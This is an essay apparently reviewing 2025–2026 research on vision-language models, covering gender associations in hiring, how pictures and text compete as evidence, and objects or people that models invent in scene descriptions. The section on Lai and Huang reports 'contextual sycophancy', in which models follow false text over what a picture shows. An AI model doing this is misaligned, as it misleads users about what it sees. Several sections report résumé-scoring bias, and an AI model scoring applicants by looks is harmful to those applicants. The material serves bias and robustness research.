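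$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}}g_i$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of closest words and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the 20 are female and 6 are male, the score is 0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest leaning in either direction.

In ten pictures without people, the average score was 0.001. Adding a man or a woman to a kitchen shifted the score in the expected direction, mostly in the tokens covering the person. The score is therefore not female for every kitchen, although ten pictures are too few to rule out such a bias in other settings.

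Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of one garment and kept the pose and scene the same. In Qwen2-VL-7B, giving construction workers a pink hat cut the male signal by about half. Nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue scrubs. They note that these shifts are comparable to the differences between whole categories of occupation.

If women wear pink more often than men, it may be reasonable evidence of whether someone is a man or a woman, but it isn't evidence of skill at construction work. A model that associates pink with women and rates women lower for that work could make someone in a pink hat less likely to get a job, even if it never sees their face. The colour experiment doesn't test this, because it measures an internal signal rather than a decision.

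A separate experiment shows that a signal of this kind can affect answers. The researchers removed one gender direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL and asked whether the person was male or female. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, though there were only 20 pictures per occupation. Across three other sets of 30 pictures, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. However, the colour test used layer 8, so the evidence that a pink hat leads to a "female" answer is still indirect.

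### Do models hide what they associate with women?

The study's main claim is that models often associate a figure with women internally but answer "male". When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, the models mostly answered "male". The table gives the percentage of "female" guesses for seven of the 15 occupations, next to the percentage of women among US workers.

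| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Florist | 66 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Nurse | 87 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

Occupational stereotypes can't explain all of this, because every model guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers. Something in the pictures themselves must matter too. For example, the generator may have drawn hairdressers with broader shoulders, and one person checking for obvious signs of gender could have missed that. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, but the comparison used only ten pictures of each kind and didn't include hairdressers.

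For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the female signal rose through the early layers, levelled off in the middle and fell sharply towards the end. The male signal for firefighters and construction workers lasted to the final layer. The researchers describe this as a filter that suppresses female associations before the model answers. A version of Qwen2-VL that hadn't been trained to follow instructions showed a milder form of the same pattern, so that training may strengthen the pattern but doesn't create it.

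The female signal fades, but it's less clear that this causes the "male" answers. By the last layers, the tokens that produce the answer may already have received the information they use from the visual tokens. The study's results support this, since adding the female direction in late layers didn't change the answers. If late visual tokens have little influence, a weaker female signal there can't explain much. The researchers caution that vectors are several times longer in late layers, so the same addition changes them proportionally less. Scaling the addition to the length of the vectors would be a fairer test.

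### How much of the scene is in one object?

A single object can reveal the setting even when the background is hidden. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) measured how much one object reveals in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and forests, and replaced everything except the object with grey. Two models then had to choose the right kind of scene from the eight, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

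| What the model saw and had to name | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, exact scene | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Object only, exact scene | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Object only, any scene where the object occurs | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Object only, indoors or outdoors | 93.8% | 85.0% |

Many of the errors were reasonable, because an object found in both bedrooms and living rooms can't show which one it came from. The models could also infer the scene without recognising the object. When they chose the wrong name for the object, LLaVA still picked the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%.

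Vilas and colleagues used a regression to find which objects reveal the most about a scene. The best predictor of a correct answer was specificity, or how exclusively an object appears in one kind of scene. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 for LLaVA and 2.0 for InternVL. Objects that are common in their scene or large in the picture also helped. Size mattered most for telling indoors from outdoors. After accounting for the other properties, the regression found no significant difference between large fixtures, such as stoves, and smaller objects, such as pans.

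Much of the knowledge about which scenes an object belongs in is available from language alone. When the researchers gave InternVL's underlying language model only the object's name, it chose a plausible scene 94% of the time, compared with 85% when InternVL was shown the object. LLaVA did better when shown the object (85%) than its language model did when given only the name (79%).

These objects came from pictures of scenes, and the study didn't test judgements about people. But if a stove can suggest a kitchen, a chef's jacket or a knife in someone's hand probably can too. Cutting two cooks out of their kitchens and placing them on a grey background would leave a lot of context in the picture. Removing it would also require changing their clothes and taking away their tools.

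The models in this experiment had to name the scene, so the experiment doesn't show that they work out the setting when the question is about something else. Some evidence suggests they might. From the first layer onwards, the strength of the correct scene label in the image tokens helped predict whether the model would answer correctly. If the image comes before the question, as it often does, those tokens can't depend on the question.

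### Reading emotion from a face and a scene

Surroundings that are irrelevant to a hiring decision can be good evidence of how someone feels. A person in tears may be happy at a wedding but unhappy at a funeral, so a model that ignored the setting would often be wrong about the person's feelings.

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on judging emotion from the face and the context together. For valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), the correlation with the reference ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.68 when the prompt also accounted for how salient the facial expression was. For basic emotions such as anger and joy, it rose from 0.60 to 0.66. A method that didn't use GPT reached 0.20 for valence and 0.51 for basic emotions. These results suggest that the balance between face and context matters, but they don't measure how much each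 contributes.

Masking parts of an image can measure how much a model relies on the face and how much on the rest of the image. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) covers every detected face with a single colour, so the model has to rely on the body and whatever else is visible. It covers the whole face because covering only the eyes or mouth is unreliable when people are far away or turned from the camera. The opposite test would mask the scene and leave the face visible. If accuracy fell much more in one test than in the other, that would show that the model relied more on what that test masked.

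How useful context appears also depends on what a benchmark counts as the right answer. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a study of people working with robots, found that a vision-language model matched outside observers' descriptions much more closely than an older system that classified facial expressions. The observers could see that someone was concentrating on a task, which a frown alone doesn't show. But the model could agree with the observers and still be wrong about what the person felt, because both may have misread the situation in the same way.

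Pointing a model to the face doesn't necessarily help. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) drew a red circle around the face and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score was 0.245 without the circle, 0.239 with it, and 0.232 with a heat map highlighting the face's movements. The model may already have been using the face, or it may have been unable to interpret the expression.

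## When a text holds the evidence, does the picture still sway the answer?

A picture can still sway the answer when a text holds the evidence, though usually not by much. The research appears to conflict. In studies of hiring, an applicant's picture changes the score or salary the model gives, even when the model also has a résumé or biography. In studies of factual questions, models often follow a sentence and disregard the picture. One possible explanation, which fits many of the results but not all, is that models follow the text when it states an answer, and looks matter when nothing in the text settles the question.

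### A photo on a résumé

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested whether a photo changes how models score job applicants. They built 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They used US population data so that gender, race, age, education and experience correlate roughly as they do among real workers. Four models read each résumé as an image and scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. They also scored a version of each résumé with a generated headshot that matched the applicant's gender, race and age.

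A gap between men's and women's average scores isn't necessarily unfair, because one group may have more experience or education. The researchers therefore divide the gap, which they call the total effect, into a direct and an indirect effect:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Total}&=E[Y_{\text{man}}]-E[Y_{\text{woman}}]\\ \text{Direct}&=E[Y_{\text{man},\,W_{\text{woman}}}]-E[Y_{\text{woman}}]\\ \text{Indirect}&=E[Y_{\text{man}}]-E[Y_{\text{man},\,W_{\text{woman}}}]\end{aligned}$$

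$Y$ is the score, $E$ is an average over applicants, and $W$ stands for the written details that can differ between men and women (education, experience, name and address). The middle quantity, $E[Y_{\text{man},\,W_{\text{woman}}}]$, is the average score men would get if their written details were like women's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women average 70 points, men average 74, and men would average 71 if they had the women's details. The total effect is 4 points, of which 1 is direct (71 − 70) and 3 are indirect (74 − 71).

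The indirect effect then splits into two paths. The job-relevant path runs through education and experience, and a US employer may be able to defend such a gap in court. The proxy path runs through name and address, which can reveal a person's gender or race but have no bearing on the job. If the men in the example get their own qualifications back first, their average might rise from 71 to 73, and their names and addresses would then add the remaining point. If they get their names and addresses back first, those might add 0.5 points and their qualifications 2.5. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, so the job-relevant path gets 2.25 points and the proxy path 0.75.

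The table shows the direct effect of gender in points, first without a photo and then with one. Positive numbers favour men, and a dagger marks estimates whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Occupation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.64† → 0.16 | −0.03 → 0.14† | −1.15† → 0.39† | 0.11 → 1.91† |
| Construction labourers | −0.32† → −0.86† | 0.14† → 7.36† | 0.02 → 1.16† | 2.96† → 0.44† |
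| Schoolteachers | 0.74† → 0.19 | −0.05 → 0.10† | −0.36† → −0.91† | 2.45† → −0.13 |
| Nurses | −0.37† → −0.14 | 0.28† → 0.20† | 0.04 → −0.58† | −0.81 → 0.94† |
| Software developers | −0.15 → −0.32† | −0.22† → 0.40† | −0.63† → −0.53† | −0.38 → 0.69† |

Yu and colleagues report that the photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 cases. They probably mean the eight in which the effect was distinguishable from zero only with a photo. In four others, it was distinguishable only without one. In the remaining eight, it was distinguishable with and without a photo, and the photo made it larger in four and smaller in four. So adding a photo sometimes increases bias and sometimes reduces it. If we leave out InternVL2's result for construction labourers, the average size of the direct effect is 0.62 points without a photo and 0.54 with one.

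There is also reason to distrust the smaller estimates. Without a photo, the model can infer gender only from the written details, and any effect of those details counts as indirect. The direct effect should therefore be zero, but 12 of the 20 estimates without a photo differ from zero. The researchers suggest that models infer gender from details such as the name and then use it, but by their own definitions, a response to a name is an indirect effect.

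I suspect the estimation method is responsible. It uses only whether the first name is typically male, typically female or neutral, so it counts any remaining influence of the name as direct. It also has to estimate how men with typically female names would score, and few such men exist. If this is right, the figures without a photo show how much error to expect, and most of the figures with a photo are no larger.

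InternVL2's result for construction labourers is far too large to explain in this way. With a photo attached, the model scored men about seven points higher than women with equivalent details. In the other four occupations, its direct effect was at most 0.4 points.

The results for race are also more consistent than those for gender. With photos, 15 of the 20 direct effects of race were distinguishable from zero, and 13 of those favoured applicants who weren't White. Without photos, nine were distinguishable, and seven of those favoured White applicants. The photos therefore seem to have shifted the scores towards applicants who weren't White, but all of these effects were below 1.3 points. They could come from something other than race, such as glasses, hairstyles or how attractive the generator made each group.

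### The look of the words

The models in *PopResume* read each résumé from an image, which may have put the text at a disadvantage. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that models make less use of words in an image than of the same words typed into the prompt, and that having the model transcribe the words first closes the gap. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 81% of the information that the answer took from the image reached it before the characters became recognisable as words inside the model. A photo might therefore sway the answer less if the résumé were typed. Yu and colleagues also tested typed résumés, but never with a photo attached.

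When text arrives as an image, its styling can matter too. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, created what they call Stealth Visual Prompts, which change the colour or contrast of words but not the words themselves. They printed 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design", and asked four models whether each was positive, neutral or negative. With these answers scored as 1, 0 and −1, the bias of a colour scheme $c$ is

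$$B_c=\bar{m}_c-\bar{m}_{\text{black}}$$

where $\bar{m}_c$ is the average score with that scheme and $\bar{m}_{\text{black}}$ is the average with all the words in black. A bias of 0.42 would result if 42 of the 100 sentences moved from neutral to positive.

Qwen2-VL-7B's bias reached 0.42 with the positive words in green or blue and −0.48 with the negative words in red, a range of 0.90. The range was 0.52 for IDEFICS2-8B but 0.12 and 0.04 for two versions of LLaVA-1.6, so the effect is not general across models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

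Each sentence contains both praise and criticism, so none has an obviously correct label. This fits the idea that looks matter when the text doesn't settle the answer. A second test used longer passages with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other. Qwen2-VL-7B always answered according to the second half, and colour made no difference. Ide and colleagues conclude that colour matters less once a model relies on position, but IDEFICS2's range rose to 0.78 in these passages, so their conclusion doesn't hold for all four models.

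The study tested how models label the tone of a sentence, which is a different task from rating a person against a job description. A model like Qwen2-VL-7B might rate an applicant higher for printing "award-winning" in green, but the study didn't test résumés.

### The same fact as a sentence and as a picture

On factual questions, models generally use a sentence better than a picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, built a benchmark called WhatIfVis from 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Each picture comes with a sentence stating the same thing. The researchers gave six open models either the picture or the sentence and told them to answer from it or to ignore it. A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for that instruction than to the alternative. The table gives the percentage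 of passes.

| Instruction | Sentence | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Use the evidence | 73.9 | 45.7 |
| Ignore the evidence | 69.5 | 68.9 |

The models were much worse at using a picture than at using a sentence, but about equally good at ignoring either. When told to ignore the picture, they still favoured the answer it showed about 31% of the time. In one example, a model given a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the picture still said that watermelon rinds are red.

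The models were given sentences and pictures that contradicted what they had learned in training, but never a sentence that contradicted a picture, so the results don't show which of the two they would follow. The sentence was also easier to use because it stated the answer, while the picture could require counting legs or judging which of two objects was heavier. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text results as an upper bound. When shown a picture, the models usually followed it on questions about colour and size, and relied on their stored knowledge for counts, weights, places and times.

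The models probably register the details of a picture even when they answer questions about it incorrectly. In a separate test, the researchers trained a system to redraw a picture from the visual tokens in a model's last layer. When the original showed an animal with the wrong number of legs, the redrawn picture had the same number 93 to 98% of the time, even though the models almost never answered questions about these animals correctly. The system had trained only on ordinary pictures, so it is unlikely to have invented the extra legs.

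The researchers also measured how often a model passed under both instructions for the same example. The advantage of text on this measure grew with model size in all three families they tested, so a larger model isn't necessarily better balanced. In Qwen3.5, the advantage rose from 18 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model to 56 in the 9-billion one.

### A sentence that contradicts the picture

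Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested models on pictures paired with conflicting text. They call it contextual sycophancy when a model follows a text over what the picture shows. Their benchmark has 998 cases, half with strange pictures and half with ordinary ones. For each strange picture, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question whose common-sense answer was wrong and a false text supporting that answer. The table shows the accuracy of six models on the strange pictures.

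| Model | Picture only | Picture and false text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell sharply, but the other five models did better with the false text than without it. One likely reason is that only the prompt with the text included an instruction to prioritize the picture. A false statement might also lead a model to check the odd detail. The results don't show that false text generally overrides a picture.

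Even GPT-5.1's sharp drop in accuracy depended on who wrote the text. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite the texts for 100 of the strange pictures, and GPT-5.1 then scored 68.0% with false text and 93.0% with true text. They don't report its accuracy without text on those 100 pictures, so we can't tell whether the rewritten false texts lowered it. Vaguer versions of the original false texts raised GPT-5.1's accuracy above its picture-only score. But the original false texts also lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 64.0% to 39.1%.

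Another experiment suggests that the text affects what GPT-5.1 reports seeing, as well as how it weighs the evidence. The researchers had each model describe the picture first, then combine its description with the false text in a second step. GPT-5.1 scored 84.2% when it saw the text only in the second step and 63.7% when it saw the text in both. The difference was smaller for the other models. Four of them also scored higher when they saw the text only in the second step, by 3.5 to 8.2 points, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 5.2 points lower.

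Text can also mislead a model without stating anything false. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", with a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. The caption doesn't mention volleyball, but the wording makes it a likely completion. They also asked simple questions about each picture, including whether the women were playing volleyball. Models still completed the caption wrongly in 2 to 10% of the cases where they had answered all these questions correctly. Errors were somewhat more common when the wording strongly favoured a wrong word.

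Answer options can have a similar effect through their length alone. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined 200 picture questions with one short correct option and three long wrong ones. The model chose a long wrong option in 72% of them. In these cases, the later layers raised the average probability of each long option to 0.31 and lowered that of the correct one to 0.10. An even split would give each option 0.25. The long options contained no evidence about the picture, so text can sway an answer without providing a reason for it.

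### Does more attention on text mean more reliance on it?

Models give a typical text token far more attention than a typical visual token, and researchers sometimes treat this as proof that text dominates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measure it with an index:

$$\mathrm{MDI}=\frac{A_T/n_T}{A_I/n_I}$$

$A_T$ and $A_I$ are the total attention on text and on the image, and $n_T$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of text and visual tokens. A value above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average visual token.

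Suppose 30 text tokens share 45% of the attention and 1,000 visual tokens share the other 55%. Each text token then gets 1.5% on average and each visual token gets 0.055%, so the index is about 27, even though the picture as a whole gets more attention than the text. The same pattern appeared in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the index was 33.1 but the image received 54.4% of the attention on the input.

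The text-dominance index therefore depends heavily on how many tokens a picture takes up. When Wu and colleagues used an existing method to drop 90% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 33.2% to 33.7%. The index may also count the attention sink at the start of the text.

The researchers then sorted the questions by their index and removed the picture. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on the fifth of questions with the highest index, and rose from 15% to 20% on the fifth with the lowest. The picture apparently mattered most where text seemed most dominant. However, the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 questions per group, so the 20-point drop could be four questions. Wu and colleagues also say that the index isn't a causal measure.

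### When the picture enters the computation

Experiments that block parts of the computation give better evidence of how a picture affects an answer. Testa, Wong and colleagues (*From Vision to Language*, 2026) showed two models short videos, each with two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one with a small error. They blocked different parts of the prompt from drawing on the video and measured how the models' preference between the descriptions changed. The video influenced the models most while they processed the answer options. Nouns in the options were especially important, while verbs mattered more for questions about the order of events.

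This matters for tests that name people's groups in the options, as VIGNETTE often does. If other models work the same way, they combine information from the picture with associations with the group's name at words such as "the Thai person". The wording could then change which information they take from the picture. However, the study tested everyday events in videos, not judgements of people's abilities.

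The timing also differs between models. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that PaliGemma-3B integrates visual information only late in its computation. *VLMs Read Aloud* found that the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, drew on evidence in roughly the same layers whether it came as text (layers 12 to 28) or as pixels (layers 14 to 30). Even in that model, the drawn words became readable only after most of those layers.

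A picture can weaken a text's influence on the answer without contradicting the text, if the model has to identify the subject of the question from the picture. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studied cases in which a text contradicts what a model learned in training. Models were more likely to keep to their stored knowledge when a picture showed the subject than when the prompt named it. The proposed explanation is that the model recognizes a pictured subject too late in its processing for the text to suppress the stored answer. When the researchers tested this by feeding visual tokens from later layers back in at the first layer, the models followed the text much more often, almost as often as when the prompt named the subject.

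### Answers that stay the same when evidence disappears

Some answers barely change when researchers hide the relevant part of a picture. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region most relevant to each question and measured how far the probabilities of the model's next token moved:

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{blur}}(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ with the original picture and $p_{\text{blur}}(w)$ is its probability with the blurred one. The score is 0 if nothing changes. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97% of the questions scored below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. But in a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole picture left only 6% of the questions below 0.05.

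The threshold is less strict than it looks. Suppose a model chooses between two people, with a probability of 0.70 for the first, and blurring lowers this to 0.55. The score is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.55}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.45}\approx 0.047$$

which still counts as insensitive. In a test for bias, a shift of 15 percentage points would be a large effect.

Zhang also found that a simple classifier could tell blurred pictures from clear ones using the image encoder's output. For 83 of the insensitive questions, the classifier was right 72 to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely token changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model fails to use it. In some of these cases, though, the model may have been right to give the same answer even if the encoder registered the blur, because a blurred bus may still look like a bus.

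Covering the evidence completely can have a much larger effect. In *Look at Where You Think*, Qwen3.5-4B answered 37.0% of questions correctly when the relevant region was hidden and 59.2% when an irrelevant region of the same size was hidden. The difference was 38.7 percentage points on V*, where the question usually depends on one small object. The model clearly uses the evidence in many of these pictures, particularly when that evidence appears in only one place.

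For hiring, these results mean that if a model's answer stays the same after a face is blurred, that is weak evidence that the face didn't matter, because the blur may leave the person's skin tone visible.

### A picture that should not matter

In some tasks, the picture changes the answer even though it is irrelevant by design. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate about 2,100 English words for concreteness (from 1 to 5) and for how easily they bring an image to mind (from 1 to 7). The questions are about the word in general, so a particular picture shouldn't affect the rating. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings when the prompt contained no picture, a plain white square, random noise, a mismatched photograph or a photograph retrieved for that word.

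The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) for words that people find hard to picture and for words that people find easy to picture.

| Model | Hard to picture, no image | Hard to picture, matched photo | Easy to picture, no image | Easy to picture, matched photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 2.67 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.03 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
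| Pixtral | 2.68 | 2.67 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Matched photographs made four of the five models clearly worse on words that are hard to picture and had smaller, mixed effects on other words. The most natural explanation is that a photograph next to a word makes the word seem easier to picture. For example, people rated "nature" 2.92 for concreteness, while Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white square or random noise and 5 with a matched photograph. Mismatched photographs also caused errors but didn't consistently raise the ratings.

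LLaVA-1.5's error on words that are hard to picture was almost as high with random noise (3.04) as with a matched photograph (3.07). The presence of an image, rather than what it shows, may therefore be what matters for that model, as it was for some models in the résumé study with social-media pictures.

Fifty people rated 500 of the same words with either a white square or a photograph. Their ratings also rose with the photograph, but they didn't lose accuracy as broadly as the models did. Some influence is therefore normal, but in the models it is too strong. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant and that it should judge only the word reduced some of the errors on words that are hard to picture. It also made the ratings of concrete words slightly worse, because the photographs had been helping with those.

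### Does text win only when it states an answer?

The proposed reconciliation works best where the text leaves the question open. In the word-rating study, the prompt gave a word but no rating, and photographs shifted the result. Ide and colleagues' short sentences supported two labels equally, and colour often decided between them, at least in two of the four models. VIGNETTE's questions gave no information about either person's ability, and adding the picture changed whom Llama-3.2 picked. The face also mattered far more when models guessed which of two people was richer than when they set a salary from a biography.

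The two halves of the claim aren't equally well supported, however. Text can outweigh a picture without stating an answer, as the captions and the long answer options show. A picture can also outweigh text that does state an answer. This happened in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* when the picture identified the subject, and most of Lai and Huang's models described strange pictures better when a false text came with them.

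The résumé studies contain the clearest exceptions. A portrait raised LLaVA-OneVision-72B's education ratings even though the résumé stated the applicant's education. InternVL2 also showed its seven-point preference for men in construction when it could read each applicant's qualifications. The reconciliation might still hold for the construction result, because a résumé never states the score itself and so arguably leaves that question open. It doesn't hold for the education ratings, and the claim is hard to test if any judgement counts as open.

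Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measure an effect. A score from 0 to 100 can shift by half a point, but a factual answer either changes or doesn't, so a picture's small influence could be the same in both cases and show up only in the hiring results. Such a shift can still affect applicants near a cut-off. If scores were spread evenly between 60 and 90, half a point would change the outcome for about one applicant in 60.

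It would be more accurate to claim that the influence of looks tends to shrink as the text provides more relevant evidence, but doesn't reliably reach zero. The available studies can't confirm this because they differ in their models, questions, pictures and texts. A direct test would keep the two cooks from VIGNETTE and change only their faces and the text. The text could first give no information about them, then give both some experience, and finally give one ten years in restaurants and the other none. If swapping the faces shifts the probabilities less at each step, the claim is right. If the shift stays the same size, the text only makes the final choice harder to reverse, without reducing the influence of the faces.

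## Are models drawn to people, or to whatever stands out?

Large, central and eye-catching objects affect models' descriptions of a scene more than they affect people's, but this doesn't fully explain models' reliance on looks. It can't account for the face-swapping results, because each new face had the same size and position as the one it replaced. Those results look more like a tendency to give the usual answer about a familiar thing, whatever the picture shows.

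### Removing one object at a time

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measured how much an object matters to a description by removing it from the picture. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, uses 307 photographs of complex scenes. GPT-4o lists the objects in each one, excluding background such as sky and ground. Another model outlines each object, and Google's image editor Nano Banana 2 removes it. The researchers skipped any object that covered more than 30% of the picture, because removing it could make the editor generate a new scene. After two people checked each removal, 1,306 edited pictures remained.

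Nineteen models and 227 people then gave a one-sentence guess at what might be happening in each picture. Each model described every picture five times. About ten people described each picture, which gave 16,603 usable descriptions, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. A language model turns every description into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score of an object $o$ is

$$S(o)=1-\operatorname{mean}_{j,k}\,\cos(a_j,b_k)$$

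where $a_j$ is the vector of one description of the original, $b_k$ is the vector of one description of the edited picture, and the mean covers every such pair. Suppose the average cosine is 0.9 after removing a pan and 0.6 after removing the cook. The pan then scores 0.1 and the cook 0.4, so the cook matters more to the description.

Depending on the model, models and people had the same highest-scoring object in 57 to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Compared with people's scores, the models' scores depended more on an object's size, its closeness to the centre and its contrast with its surroundings, and less on whether it was a person. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pattern held with a different image editor and with other ways of turning sentences into vectors.

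Wen and colleagues identify size as the main reason models and people disagree. Size is the best candidate so far, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The models that relied on size most tended to match people's choices least, with a correlation of −0.61. However, the comparison covers only 19 models, several from the same families, and its p-value of 0.021 rises to about 0.08 after correcting for the four properties tested.

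A low score also doesn't always mean a model overlooked an object. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to "a bunch of trash". Models could often still infer the fishing from what was left, so for them the rod scored low, below a larger white bird. Their inference was arguably better than people's, but the method counts it as a mismatch.

Attention maps did not help identify the objects that mattered. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the ranking of objects by peak attention had a correlation of −0.34 with their ranking by this method, and two maps that use gradients did little better (−0.30 and −0.24). The negative correlations are odd because object size should push them upward. Large objects cover more patches, so they have more chances to include one with high attention, and they also tend to score higher when removed. Results from one small model aren't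 enough to explain this.

### People who aren't in the picture

Wen and colleagues give two possible reasons why removing a person changes the models' descriptions less than it changes descriptions written by humans. Models may mention visible people less often than humans do, or they may mention people who aren't there. If the cook is removed from a kitchen scene and the model still writes that someone is preparing a meal, the score hardly changes.

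The same group's follow-up, *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026), favours the second explanation. The group tested 22 open models on the same pictures. The models mentioned visible people about as often as human captions did, but they also mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions for scenes with nobody in them, compared with 12.5% of human captions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 did so in more than half of theirs. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 was further from human captions than GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra was further still.

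When models mentioned a person who wasn't in the picture, the first word they used for that person was "person" or "someone" in about four out of five cases. They added people far more often to scenes with tableware, tools or devices than to scenes with animals or plants, so they seem to infer a user from the objects. The prompt, a question about what might be happening, encourages this. How often models mention people also depends on the type of picture. On another set of photographs, many of them close-ups of single objects, eight of the models mentioned a person in only 11.7% of captions.

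Fine-tuning provides further evidence. Madinei and colleagues trained the 22 models to prefer captions that don't mention absent people, which reduced such mentions to about the human rate. Removing a person from a picture then changed all 22 models' descriptions more than before, relative to removing other objects. However, only 102 of the edited pictures had lost their only person. When other people remained, the models could mention people without inventing them, so something else must explain any gap there. Differing numbers of descriptions may also exaggerate the gap. The correlation between people's scores and whether the object was a person is 0.36 with all ten or so captions per picture but 0.24 with one, and the original study used only five for models.

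These results are compatible with the claim that models focus on people when judging them. The description task measures whether the presence of a person matters, not which person it is, so a model could write "someone is cooking" for either of VIGNETTE's two cooks and still pick the man every time it has to choose a chef. A question about who should get a job also directs the model to the people, which fits Raj and colleagues' finding that the active attention heads mostly lined up with faces and clothing.

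The task can change which parts of a picture a model selects. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models from the Qwen and Gemma families output points in a picture as a stand-in for eye fixations. The points clustered near the centre when the task was free viewing, but not when it was searching for an object. People showed a centre bias in both tasks. Because the points come from the models' output, they may not match the internal attention weights.

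Size could still affect which of two people a model chooses if one takes up more of the frame. Researchers could test this by enlarging each person in turn and checking whether the model chooses whichever one is larger.

### The fifth leg

Familiarity can override what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the source of the Audi logo with five circles, tested models on altered versions of well-known things, such as animals with an extra leg, flags with a missing star and chessboards with a missing piece. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the originals correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the original. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly 2% of the time. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds got 94% right.

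The 17.05% average is too high as a measure of counting accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, close to chance. Without those questions, the average is about 11%.

The researchers then removed the backgrounds, which raised accuracy by 21.09 points. The table shows what happened to the other answers.

| Answer | With background | Without background |
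|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Wrong, matching the familiar version | 75.7% | 35.1% |
| Wrong in another way | 7.2% | 26.7% |

Without the background, familiar answers fell by about 41 points, but correct answers rose by only about half as much. The models relied less on what they expected, but they were still poor at counting.

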